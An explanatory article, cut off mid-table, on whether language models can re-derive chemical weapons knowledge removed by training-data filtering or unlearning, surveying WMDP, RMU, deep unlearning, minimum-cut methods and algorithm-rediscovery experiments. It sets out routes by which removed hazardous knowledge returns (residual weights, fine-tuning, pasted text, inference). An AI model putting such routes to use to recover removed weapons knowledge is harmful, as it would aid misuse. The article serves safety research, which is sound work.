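# Can AI models re-derive chemical weapons knowledge that has been removed from them?

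## What is removed from a model, and what re-derivation means

Large language models are programs that learn to predict text, and in the process absorb facts from the books, papers and web pages in their training data. A small part of that text concerns chemical weapons. Developers commonly train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but refusals sometimes fail, and the facts remain in the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In fact-level removal, a developer takes specific hazardous facts out of the model and tries to keep its general knowledge of the subject, so that it can still help a chemistry student but has nothing dangerous to disclose.

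Re-derivation means inferring a removed fact from related knowledge the model still has, as a student who has forgotten a formula may work it out from others she remembers. If models can do this with chemical weapons facts, removal gives less protection than a test of the missing facts would suggest.

### Filtering before training, unlearning after it

Filtering removes hazardous text from the training data before the model reads it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter of this kind for biology. The researchers had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous topics, and searched every training document for those terms. More than 91% of the documents passed without further review. The rest went to a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely a document is to be hazardous, and the filter removed those that scored above a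 threshold. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation required for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the term list had caught, about 8% of the main training set.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, used a single classifier to find text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the margin over chance, with no significant loss on the general tests. When the researchers set a stricter threshold, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology.

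Companies already filter the training data of released models, though they publish few details. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. According to that documentation, the company filtered the training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a newer variant that filters individual tokens, the word fragments a model reads, instead of accepting or rejecting whole documents as older filters do.

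Unlearning starts with a model that has already been trained on the unwanted text. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as eliminating the influence of chosen targets, and the capabilities that go with them, while preserving performance on everything else. The examples to be forgotten are called the forget set, and those to be kept are called the retain set. In exact unlearning, the developer deletes the forget set and retrains the model from scratch on the remaining data. This is the gold standard, but it is usually too expensive for a large model, so most research concerns approximate methods that adjust the existing weights.

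Many of these methods minimise a single quantity, which *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) gives in its general form:

total loss = forgetting loss + λ × retention loss

A loss is a number that training reduces. The forgetting loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retention loss falls as it gets better on the retain set. The weight λ sets how much the retention loss counts relative to the forgetting loss. A small λ makes the model forget thoroughly but may also remove much other knowledge, while a large λ preserves its general ability but may leave some of the target knowledge in place. A simple method called gradient difference lowers the probability that the model gives to the correct text on the forget set and raises it on the retain set.

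The formula takes the division between the two sets as given. Liu and colleagues point out that dividing them requires deciding when facts logically imply one another, which is often hard. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as still in its early stages, with basic problems of definition and evaluation unsolved.

### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

Much of this research relies on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, released in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). (The Center for AI Safety's announcement of the first release, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives 4,157 questions, a figure that still circulates.) The questions are less dangerous than the knowledge they stand in for. Experts wrote them about material that is closely related to the hazardous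 facts or leads up to them, and removed anything they judged sensitive. Of the 408 chemistry questions, 127 test general knowledge of the materials and 78 concern synthesis.

Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which acts on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. For each token of hazardous text, the forgetting loss is the squared distance between the activations at one chosen layer and a large, fixed random vector. Training therefore pushes those activations towards noise, and later layers can extract little information from them. For harmless text, the retention loss is the squared distance between the new activations and those of the original model, which discourages changes to how the model processes ordinary text. A weight α combines the two terms, as λ does above.

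On Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Overall accuracy on MMLU, a broad academic exam, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, so RMU had removed knowledge of a neighbouring subject along with the target.

In the best-known demonstration of RMU, Li and colleagues applied it only to biology and cybersecurity, so their results do not show whether it can remove chemical weapons knowledge. They left out chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit of unlearning the material would outweigh the loss of general ability. Zephyr-7B scored 45.8% on the chemistry questions both before and after the procedure.

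WMDP is also limited here because it measures recall. In the standard set-up, the score depends on which of four letters the model rates most likely, and the model writes out no reasoning first. A low score is therefore fair evidence that the model cannot recall the facts, but much weaker evidence that it could not work them out with time to think. Li and colleagues also caution that a model with a high score may lack the reasoning ability to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The multiple-choice format adds noise too, as O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer earns 46% on the biology part.

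These limits make a result like that of Chen and colleagues hard to interpret. Their filtered model still scored 5.8 points above chance, but the score doesn't show whether this came from hazardous documents that the classifier missed, clues in the answer options, or inference from general science.

### Four ways a removed fact can reappear

A developer who finds that a model can again produce a removed fact needs to know how the model recovered it, because a fix for one route may not work for another.

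**Residual knowledge.** Unlearning sometimes blocks the usual path to a fact while the weights still store it. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) gives a harmless example, the birth year of a person named Julia Brown. After unlearning by any of three common methods, the models answered incorrectly, but they recalled the year after a round of further training. Li and colleagues concede that their own method, RMU, which changes only three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it erases it. The remedy is better removal, or filtering the training data, which keeps the fact out of the weights provided the filter catches every document that contains it.

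**Retraining.** Someone with access to the weights, or to a service that lets customers fine-tune a model, can train it on the missing material again. This route overlaps with residual knowledge, but speed helps to tell them apart, because a fact that returns after very little training was probably still in the model. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model treated with RMU regained its original performance on the forgotten text within 50 training steps, while a strictly filtered model took 350. O'Brien and colleagues report a wider gap at larger scale. Their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards applied after training had withstood. A company that keeps its weights private can block most retraining by controlling who may fine-tune the model. Nobody can control this for an open-weight model, so its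 protection depends on how much the retraining costs and how hard the text is to find.

**Text supplied from outside.** A model with no trace of a fact may still use it when a user pastes in a document that contains it or a search tool fetches one. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the answers to questions, the models did well on those questions. More thorough removal cannot prevent this, because the knowledge was never in the weights. Screening prompts, tool results and answers can help, as can training that disrupts how a model processes hazardous text. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution when both retraining and supplied text get around it.

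**Re-derivation** occurs when a model infers a fact that is gone from its weights, using what remains, without anyone training the fact back in or supplying it. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, illustrates the underlying problem with animals. Suppose a model identifies a cat by its ears, eyes and tail, a tiger as a cat that is also big and striped, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. If a developer removes "tiger" perfectly, every ingredient of the concept survives, because the model still uses "cat" in its own right and "big" and "striped" for zebras. A user can then describe a big, striped cat and have the model reason about tigers as before.

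The example is a hybrid, since the user provides the description and the model provides the rest. In the pure case the model would assemble the description unaided, which is harder, but the argument about remedies holds for both. Shumailov and colleagues stress that even exact unlearning fails here, because a model that never saw a tiger is in the same position as one that has forgotten it. A developer can remove the ingredients as well, which makes the model worse at answering questions about zebras, or leave them in and filter what users ask and what the model produces. Shumailov and colleagues favour filtering, but acknowledge that it has limits too.

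Superficial unlearning removes only the target fact and leaves the facts that imply it. Deep unlearning also removes enough of those other facts that the model can no longer deduce the target, and how many that takes is a separate question.

### Why chemistry raises the question

In some subjects, the facts are largely independent. If Julia Brown's birth year is removed from a model, the model may be unable to work it out from anything else it knows about her. But in chemistry, general principles apply to many molecules. For example, a carboxylic acid and an alcohol can combine to form an ester. A student who knows this can propose how to make isoamyl acetate, an ester, without having read a recipe for it. Similarly, a model may be able to propose a synthesis that isn't stored in its weights as a separate fact.

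Chemists have a systematic version of this skill, called retrosynthesis, in which they plan a synthesis backwards. They start from the target molecule, ask which simpler molecules could react to form it, and repeat the question for each of those until only available materials are left. The banana ester needs only one step. Software can also search for such plans, using reaction rules that people have written or that the program has learned from data.

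Reactions that look sound on paper can give poor yields or unwanted products, and much of what makes a synthesis succeed is practical detail that general principles do not determine. So there are at least two questions, which need separate answers: whether a model can propose a plausible route, and whether it can supply what a person would need to carry it out.

Reasoning models make both issues more pressing. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. An ordinary model that answers at once depends heavily on what it can recall. A reasoning model can break a problem into steps, try an approach and drop it, and combine facts that no training document put together, which is what re-derivation would take. Removed material can also surface in the trace as well as in the answer. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025)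 reports that standard methods fail to clear sensitive information from the trace.

The same generality explains why developers hesitate to remove more. Li and colleagues had doubts about unlearning chemistry, and Chen and colleagues saw losses under aggressive filtering. Both suggest that hazardous chemistry is hard to separate from ordinary chemistry. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants a model to answer high-school chemistry questions but contain no knowledge of explosives, two goals that conflict.

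### What a direct test would need

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) describes a test of re-derivation in scientific discovery, not weapons. The experimenter picks a known result and removes its forget-closure from the model, meaning the result, its paraphrases and everything that leads to it. The model then tries to derive the result again in a setting that allows constructive reasoning, and an independent checker determines whether it has succeeded. The result counts as re-derived only if none of the removed material has leaked back in.

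The paper's examples come from mathematics and programming, where software can verify a proof or run a program against hidden tests. A test on chemical weapons would need a different design. To measure the value of removing facts as developers do it, the experimenters would remove the hazardous facts but leave general chemistry in place, because the question is what a model can rebuild from general chemistry. The cleanest comparison would be between two models trained from scratch, identical except that the hazardous text was filtered out of one model's training data, with further checks for documents the filter had missed. The models would work without outside sources and have room to reason at length. Cleared experts would grade the answers, since no program can certify that a proposed synthesis works, and the experimenters could safely publish only totals.

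No research group appears to have published such a test on chemical agents as of October 2026, although a more thorough search might find one. The available evidence is mostly indirect and comes from logic puzzles, invented facts, mathematics, biology, the synthesis of ordinary molecules, and developers' own risk assessments. How much of it applies to chemical weapons has to be argued case by case.

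## When a removed fact can still be deduced

In the tiger example, a user recovers a removed concept by combining others that the model keeps. Logicians have an exact way to state how much a reasoner could recover like this. Let K be the set of facts that a model knows, and R a set of rules for drawing conclusions from facts. The deductive closure, written Ω(K, R), contains every fact in K and every conclusion reached by applying the rules to those facts and to earlier conclusions until nothing new follows.

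The researchers who proposed deep unlearning in 2024 built their definition on this idea. Suppose a developer wants a model to lose the fact k, and the procedure actually removes a set of facts U. Superficial unlearning requires only that U contains k. Deep unlearning requires that

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K \ U stands for the facts that remain. In words, no chain of deductions from the remaining facts may lead back to k. The definition does not depend on how the facts went missing, so it also covers a model whose developer filtered the training data. A filter that catches every document stating k, but passes the textbooks that imply it, achieves only the superficial kind of removal.

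### A family worked through by hand

The original experiments used family relationships, which are simple enough to follow on paper. Suppose a model knows four facts about Camila, her husband Xavier and their child Wyatt:

1. Wyatt is Camila's child.
2. Camila is Wyatt's mother.
3. Xavier is Camila's husband.
4. Xavier is Wyatt's father.

Suppose also that two rules hold. Under Rule A, if a woman is someone's mother, that person is her child. Under Rule B, if a woman's husband is someone's father, that person is her child.

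A developer wants to remove fact 1 from a model. Deleting only that fact achieves little, because the model can still deduce it from fact 2 using rule A. If the developer deletes fact 2 as well, the model can still deduce fact 1 from facts 3 and 4 together using rule B, so the developer must also delete either fact 3 or fact 4. The sets {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} are both minimal deep unlearning sets, because removing either set blocks every deduction of fact 1, and restoring any one fact in the set makes fact 1 recoverable again. Deleting all four facts would also work, but one of the deletions would be unnecessary.

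A minimal set is usually much smaller than a forget-closure, which includes everything that leads to the result, because removing one premise is enough to stop a deduction.

The researchers scored unlearning methods on two quantities. Recall (the statistical term, which has nothing to do with memory here) measures how much of a minimal set the method has removed. Since there may be several minimal sets, the score uses whichever one the method came closest to completing:

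recall = the largest value of |U ∩ U\*| / |U\*| over all minimal sets U\*

Accuracy measures how many of the other facts survive:

accuracy = |(K \ U\*) \ U| / |K \ U\*|

U\* is the minimal set that gave the recall score, and the vertical bars denote the number of members in a set. Suppose the model knows ten facts, the four above and six about jobs and birthplaces, and a method removes facts 1 and 2 along with Xavier's job. It has removed two of the three facts in U\*, so recall is 2/3. It has kept six of the seven facts outside U\*, so accuracy is 6/7, or about 86%. The target can still be deduced with rule B, even though these scores may look respectable.

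If recall is below 1, a perfect reasoner can still deduce the removed fact, because blocking every deduction requires removing at least one whole minimal set.

### How four unlearning methods did

The researchers created a fictional dataset for their test, called EDU-RELAT. It has 100 people, 400 facts about their family relationships, 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs) and 48 rules of deduction. Because the people do not exist, no model could have read about them elsewhere, and the researchers knew exactly which facts could be deduced. They trained GPT2-XL, Phi-1.5, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b on the facts until the models had memorised them. These models have between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

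They then chose 55 family facts and tried to remove them one at a time, with four methods:

- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse and makes the target text less likely.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes the target less likely, but limits how far the model drifts from its original state.
- The task vector method first overtrains a copy of the model on the target, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.
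- A method named Who's Harry Potter makes a similar subtraction on the model's next-word probabilities.

Each has a setting that controls how aggressively it forgets, so the researchers could trace the trade-off between recall and accuracy.

No method reached 0.8 on both measures with any of the models. Gradient ascent on Llama2-7b came closest. At a recall of 0.8, the model kept on average 77% of the other facts, and with accuracy held at 80% or more, recall was 0.75. Even when removing a single fact, every method either fell well short of removing a complete minimal set or lost more than 20% of the unrelated facts. The Who's Harry Potter method did far worse than the others, because past a certain point a more aggressive setting had no further effect.

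The threshold of 0.8 was lenient, because the target can still be deduced unless recall is 1. A smaller source of error could make the methods look worse than they are. Finding every minimal set is computationally hard, so the researchers used an approximate algorithm, which found between 6 and 17 sets for more than half of the facts. If it missed a set that a method had nearly completed, the true recall was higher than reported.

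Gradient ascent could achieve superficial unlearning, removing only the target fact, without losing much else. Deep unlearning was harder because it also removes supporting facts, and a single family fact can require the removal of more than ten. The damage was greatest close to the target. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts at the required recall, but only about 60% of the family facts. Li and colleagues found similar damage when RMU removed a model's knowledge of virology along with the hazardous biology.

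In a later version of the work, the researchers added real-world facts that take one step to deduce, and again concluded that current methods either fail to unlearn deeply or remove too much.

### Whether the model itself makes the deduction

These scores measure what a perfect reasoner could recover. The researchers checked which facts each model still knew and then applied the 48 rules themselves, without asking the models to carry out the deductions. A small language model might well have failed at many of them, so a model may be unable to re-derive a removed fact even when it follows from what the model still knows.

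Later work has come closer to testing this. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) took account of how confident a model is in a fact, rather than assuming it either knows the fact or doesn't. They extracted connected real-world facts from the models under test and had a separate language model judge whether the target fact could still be inferred. On this measure, they concluded, current methods often remove much less than they appear to. However, the judge is a powerful model given careful instructions, so its verdict again shows what a good reasoner could infer from the remaining facts.

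*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the unlearned models directly with questions that require several steps. The questions are built from single facts in the Harry Potter novels and in a collection based on Wikidata, a public database. One such fact is that a man named Louis Joseph was a citizen of France. The question asks on which continent he held citizenship without mentioning France, so the model has to supply the country. Other questions require the model to eliminate alternatives, apply a general rule to a case, or reason backwards from a false consequence, and there are six such patterns in all. The score, forget quality, is the percentage by which a model's accuracy falls after unlearning.

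How thoroughly a fact seemed to have been removed depended heavily on the type of reasoning a question required. With the task vector method on Llama-3.1-8B, forget quality was 63.5% on chained questions like the one about Louis Joseph, but 27.6% on questions that require backward reasoning. Gradient ascent on the same model scored 88.6% on the backward questions but 33.3% on questions that require elimination. With two of the six methods tested on that model, accuracy on rule-based questions rose after unlearning. A developer who tests only one type of question could easily misjudge how much the model has forgotten.

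The question about Louis Joseph uses the removed fact as a step toward another answer, so these results don't show that a model can re-derive that fact from others. A model that answers correctly may still have the fact in its weights, which would be residual knowledge, or it may have guessed the continent from a French-sounding name.

### Removing enough to break every path

If a model can deduce a removed fact from supporting facts it still knows, a developer could try to find those facts and remove just enough of them to prevent the deduction. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, propose a three-stage method for this called Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts, or DUMIC. It selects the facts for the forget set, and an existing algorithm then makes the model forget them. The paper's running example is the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley, two characters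 in the Harry Potter novels, are siblings. A model that loses this fact may still know who their parents are and could deduce it from that.

**Search.** The program prompts the model for facts about Ron and collects the people and things in its answer. It then uses a decoding technique called the Jacobian lens to find others that appear in the model's intermediate activations but not in the answer. For each candidate, it prompts the model to state what relation, if any, connects the candidate to Ron. It repeats the process from every new name and records each path that reaches Ginny within a set number of steps.

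**Select.** Many of these paths don't support the target. Two people may have attended the same school, for instance, without being related. So a language model judges whether the facts on each path, taken together and without outside knowledge, support the target. The program also uses a multiple-choice question, with "unknown" as an option, to check that the model being treated knows each fact. It adjusts the model's confidence on these questions to match how often the model is right.

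The surviving paths form a network between Ron and Ginny. In the **sever** step, the program looks for a cut, which is a set of facts whose removal breaks every path. It weights each fact by the model's confidence in it, picks the cut with the lowest total weight, and adds those facts to the forget set, which already contains the target.

A small example with invented confidence values shows how the last stage works. Suppose the search has found six supporting facts:

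- Arthur is Ron's father (0.80).
- Arthur is Ginny's father (0.90).
- Fred is Ron's brother (0.85).
- Arthur is Fred's father (0.85).
- Molly is Ron's mother (0.95).
- Molly is Ginny's mother (0.85).

There are three paths from Ron to Ginny: through Arthur, through Fred and then Arthur, and through Molly. The fact that Arthur is Ginny's father is on the first two, so removing it breaks both, and it has a weight of 0.90. Breaking them without removing it would mean removing two other facts, with a combined weight of at least 1.65. On Molly's path, the fact with the lower weight has a weight of 0.85. The best cut therefore removes two facts with a total weight of 1.75. The model loses three facts including the target, instead of the seven it would lose if the program removed all the support.

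### Results on two larger models

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, open-weight models several times larger than those in the first experiments. They extracted 4,122 relations from the seven Harry Potter novels as a reference, then chose for each model the 100 facts it knew that had the most supporting paths. They compared three forget sets. The first contained only the 100 targets. The second added every supporting fact the search had found, for a total of 616 examples for Qwen and 639 for Gemma. The third added only the facts in the cut, for a total of 236 for Qwen and 232 for Gemma. They applied five unlearning algorithms to each forget set.

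Their effectiveness score looks at the supporting paths in the reference. The confidence of a path is the lowest confidence the model has in any fact on it, since a deduction needs all of its premises. A path counts as broken, and scores 1, if the model now gets at least one of its facts wrong or answers "unknown". Otherwise the score is

(confidence before − confidence after) / confidence before

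so a path whose confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.6 scores one third. The researchers average over the paths for each target and then over targets. To measure side effects, they sampled 30 neighbouring facts per target that play no part in deducing it, and counted how often the model gave the same answer as before. They also ran MMLU for general knowledge and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Three of the ten combinations of model and algorithm came out as follows:

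| Model and algorithm | Facts removed | Effectiveness | Local knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| | All supporting facts | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| | Minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | Targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| | All supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | Minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |
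| Gemma, NPO with a retention loss | Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| | All supporting facts | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |
| | Minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |

Before any unlearning, Qwen scored 0.900 on reasoning and Gemma scored 0.814. For all five algorithms and both models, the cut was more effective than removing only the targets.

In the middle rows, removing all the support with gradient ascent reduced Gemma's local knowledge and reasoning to zero. With the cut, they were 0.905 and 0.698, most of what the model had started with. But effectiveness also dropped from 1.000 to 0.690, so the cut did less damage partly because the model forgot less. The perfect score may be misleading, because a wrong answer to any fact on a path counts as success, and a model that no longer answers anything properly will break every path. Gemma's MMLU score fell only slightly in this case, from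 0.760 to 0.738, perhaps because that test compares the probabilities the model gives each option, while the reasoning tasks require it to write out a solution.

Some of the improvement came from using a bigger forget set. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the targets-only set for Qwen to 236 examples, the same size as the cut, its effectiveness with gradient ascent rose from 0.799 to 0.871. The cut reached 0.926, so choosing the right facts accounts for less than half of the total gain. With every algorithm, the model also lost more local knowledge under the cut than under the enlarged set.

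The results were weaker when the researchers used low-rank adaptation, a form of training that takes less compute and adjusts only a small set of added weights. Removing only the targets gave negative scores with three of the five algorithms, which means that on balance the model had become more confident of the facts that imply the targets. The cut raised the score in every case, but one algorithm's score was still slightly below zero.

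Scale is a bigger concern when removing a whole subject. On Qwen, the average effectiveness of the cut was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. The worst of the five algorithms fell from 0.996 to 0.485. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have found fewer of the supporting paths for the additional targets, which would leave the missed paths uncut. Even for the 100 main targets on Gemma, the search kept 1,376 valid paths, against 2,794 when the researchers searched their reference graph. They could check against the complete text of the novels, but a developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge would have no comparable record of everything that implies it.

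The number of connections a fact has may not be a good predictor of whether it survives unlearning, either. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) studied facts about Harry Potter and United States senators in four models. Before unlearning, the models were more likely to recall facts that were closely tied to the rest of their knowledge, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. Shah and colleagues report that this pattern reversed after unlearning.

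### How well the analogy holds for chemistry

None of these experiments involved chemistry, and the comparison holds only in some respects. The basic logic carries over, since a synthesis may be deducible from information left in the model.

In the earlier banana ester example, the target fact is that isoamyl acetate can be made from acetic acid and isoamyl alcohol. This follows from the general rule for forming esters and the fact that this acid and this alcohol correspond to the molecule's two halves. In the family experiments, the rules were fixed and the researchers could remove only facts. A language model learns chemical rules as well as facts, so in principle a developer could remove either.

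Both options would make the model worse at ordinary chemistry. The rule about esters also explains how to make ethyl acetate, a common solvent, as well as oil of wintergreen and the polyester in clothing, so a model without it would be a poor chemistry tutor. Removing only the fact about the molecule would not be enough, because anyone who knows how chemists name esters can work out the two halves from the name "isoamyl acetate". The developer would have to remove the naming convention as well, and that would affect every other ester. Unlike Ron's parentage, which supports a handful of conclusions about one family, an elementary rule of chemistry supports an enormous number, nearly all of them legitimate.

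The current version of DUMIC would not account for this difference. It weights each fact by the model's confidence in it, so a rule used throughout chemistry would get about the same weight as a detail about a single compound if the model had high confidence in both. A version for chemistry would have to weight each item by the legitimate uses that depend on it. It would also need a different search method, because DUMIC looks for chains of relations between two named things, and a synthesis plan applies general rules to several facts at once. If such a method worked as intended, it might often find no way to block a deduction without a substantial loss of legitimate uses. Chen and colleagues saw losses in ordinary chemistry with a stricter filter, which is consistent with this, although they were not trying to block deductions.

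The analogy is weakest on the reliability of the rules. Even rule B has exceptions in real life, since Wyatt might be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. That possibility could be ruled out in EDU-RELAT because the family was invented, but chemists can't rule out exceptions in the same way. A rule about how a certain group of atoms reacts holds for many molecules but fails where a neighbouring group gets in the way or a different reaction happens faster. Someone who applied the rules of chemistry mechanically would deduce many reactions that do not work, as well as those that do.

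Errors also build up over a sequence of steps. Suppose a model gets each step of a plan right nine times in ten, and its mistakes are independent. A five-step plan would then be entirely right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and a ten-step plan about 35%. Wang and colleagues' measure, which takes the lowest confidence on a path, would give 0.9 in both cases. This measure is reasonable for family facts, where the only question is whether the model knows each premise, but it would overstate the reliability of a long chemical deduction.

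Chemistry also differs from family trees in that a problem often has more than one acceptable answer. *GONE* (2026), a benchmark that includes tests of deep unlearning, bases its main measures on Wikidata facts because chains of such facts lead to a single right answer. A molecule often has several workable syntheses. This makes re-derivation easier in one way, because a model can arrive at any synthesis that works, not just the one the developer removed. It must still tell sound proposals from unsound ones, or leave a person to find out in a laboratory. The exceptions to the rules therefore offer some protection, but how much depends on how well the model knows them, and many are in ordinary chemistry textbooks whose content a developer would want the model to keep.

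## Experiments that remove a result and ask for it again

The deduction experiments mostly measured what a capable reasoner could infer from the facts a model still has. A more direct test is to remove a result from a model, give it a problem that requires the result, and see whether it finds the result again. Robert Yang, an independent researcher, proposed this in *Unlearning as Ablation*, the paper that introduced the forget-closure. (In machine learning, an ablation removes part of a system to see how the rest performs.) Yang wanted to know whether language models can produce scientific knowledge or only recombine what they have read. *Unlearning as Ablation* is a position paper and reports no results.

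In Yang's proposal, the experimenter first makes the model unlearn the forget-closure, then looks for remnants by asking indirect questions, examining the model's activations, and checking whether a little retraining brings the knowledge back. After these checks, the model receives a set of permitted axioms and tools and tries to derive the result.

The difficulty of the test depends on where the experimenter draws the line between the closure and the axioms. The closure covers everything that leads to the result, which taken literally would include the axioms, but the axioms have to stay because no model could pass unless the result followed from them. The more intermediate results the experimenter removes, the longer the derivation the model has to complete. Deep unlearning has the opposite aim, since it succeeds only when the model can't derive the result from what remains.

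Yang suggests starting with a theorem of medium difficulty and a fast method for finding a word in a text, because software can check the answers. Yang mentions chemistry only as a possible extension, in which a model would unlearn a well-known synthesis and then be asked to rediscover it from reaction rules. Yang notes that this would require careful work on the closure and a way of verifying answers suited to chemistry.

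### Removing twenty algorithms

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 20 classic algorithms, including Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers and Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths. They used three open-weight models. Two were reasoning models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking (4 billion parameters) and Gemma-4-12B (12 billion), and the third was an ordinary model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct (4 billion). They removed one algorithm at a time from each model, which produced 60 unlearned models.

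They did not remove the whole forget-closure, so a model that had lost Dijkstra's algorithm could still describe slower ways to find shortest paths and a similar algorithm for a different problem. This makes the test less strict than Yang's, but closer to what a developer does when removing hazardous facts and keeping the rest of the subject.

To remove an algorithm, the researchers used a forget set of 40 to 60 questions about it. The model answered each question 16 times, and a second language model judged the answers. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was readable and disclosed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

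advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16 answers) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If four of the 16 answers earn the reward, those four each have an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If none earns it, training has no difference in reward to learn from. This usually happened at the start, when the models nearly always disclosed the algorithm. The researchers therefore first trained each model on about 3,000 examples of replying as if it did not know the algorithm. They made these by replacing the algorithm's name in a question with a random string, recording the model's reply, and putting the real name back.

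To measure forgetting, the researchers asked roughly 50 more questions for each algorithm and had a judge examine the reasoning and the answers. On average, 96% of responses from Qwen3-4B-Thinking revealed nothing about the removed algorithm, compared with 94% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 90% for Gemma.

The models then received programming problems that called for the missing algorithm. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the model had to write a program that finds the shortest distance from one point to every other in a network of one-way roads. The algorithm repeatedly takes the nearest point it has not yet dealt with and checks whether going through that point shortens any other route. If the road from A to B has length 10, the road from A to C has length 5, and the road from C to B has length 2, then the algorithm, starting at A, takes C first and lowers the distance to B from 10 to 7. Slower methods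 give the same answers, so the problem also limits computing time.

A model had up to 20 rounds to reason, run code and submit a program. The program passed only if it gave the right output on every test and ran about as fast as a reference program. When a program failed, the same unlearned model, given a different prompt, acted as a verifier and explained what was wrong without giving the solution. The researchers wrote eight versions of each problem and ran 128 trials per algorithm at each of three hint levels: no hint, a general hint about the approach, and step-by-step instructions in plain language.

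### What the models recovered

Zhao and colleagues report coverage, the percentage of the 20 algorithms that a model recovered in at least one trial, and the recovery rate, the percentage of all trials that succeeded. The table gives coverage first, with the recovery rate in brackets.

| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
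| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95% (80.7%) | 50% (30.1%) | 65% (38.8%) | 100% (72.5%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 85% (38.0%) | 30% (6.6%) | 45% (13.3%) | 80% (46.6%) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 100% (80.3%) | 55% (35.2%) | 70% (40.5%) | 100% (73.2%) |

Without hints, at least one model recovered each of 11 of the 20 algorithms. Models recovered some of these in almost every trial. For example, Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered Huffman coding, a method for compressing text, in 93.8% of trials, and Gemma recovered it in 99.2%.

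Models were less likely to recover harder algorithms. As a rough measure of difficulty, Zhao and colleagues used the eight-level ratings that Luogu, a competitive programming site, gives to standard problems. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms rated at level 2 or 3. No model recovered any of the six rated from 4 to 7, or either of the two that had no rating.

The only easy algorithm that was not rediscovered was Moore's majority vote, which finds the item that makes up more than half of a list. It keeps one candidate and a counter, adds one when the next item matches the candidate, subtracts one when it doesn't, and adopts a new candidate whenever the counter has reached zero. The program is only a few lines long, but it isn't obvious that the final candidate must be the majority item. A short answer can be hard to rediscover if it depends on an unexpected idea.

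The two Qwen models are the same size, so comparing them gives some indication of how much reasoning helps. The reasoning model recovered ten algorithms and the ordinary model six. The reasoning model recovered Huffman coding in most trials, while the ordinary model never did, although it had solved that problem 83.6% of the time before unlearning. This fits the concern that reasoning models are better at re-derivation. However, reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because the two models had different training and the reasoning model was much better at these problems to begin with.

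### Why some failures are hard to interpret

A failure after unlearning means little if the model could not solve the problem before. Without hints, neither Qwen model produced Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, even before unlearning. Gemma had solved all 20 problems before unlearning, so its failures are the most informative. The next table shows Gemma's recovery rates for the nine algorithms that no unlearned model recovered without hints.

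| Algorithm and its purpose | Original, no hint | Original, step-by-step hint | Unlearned, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore vote: find the majority item | 95.3% | 85.9% | 87.5% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt: find a word in a text | 89.1% | 93.8% | 85.9% |
| Pollard's rho: factor a large number | 88.3% | 90.6% | 68.8% |
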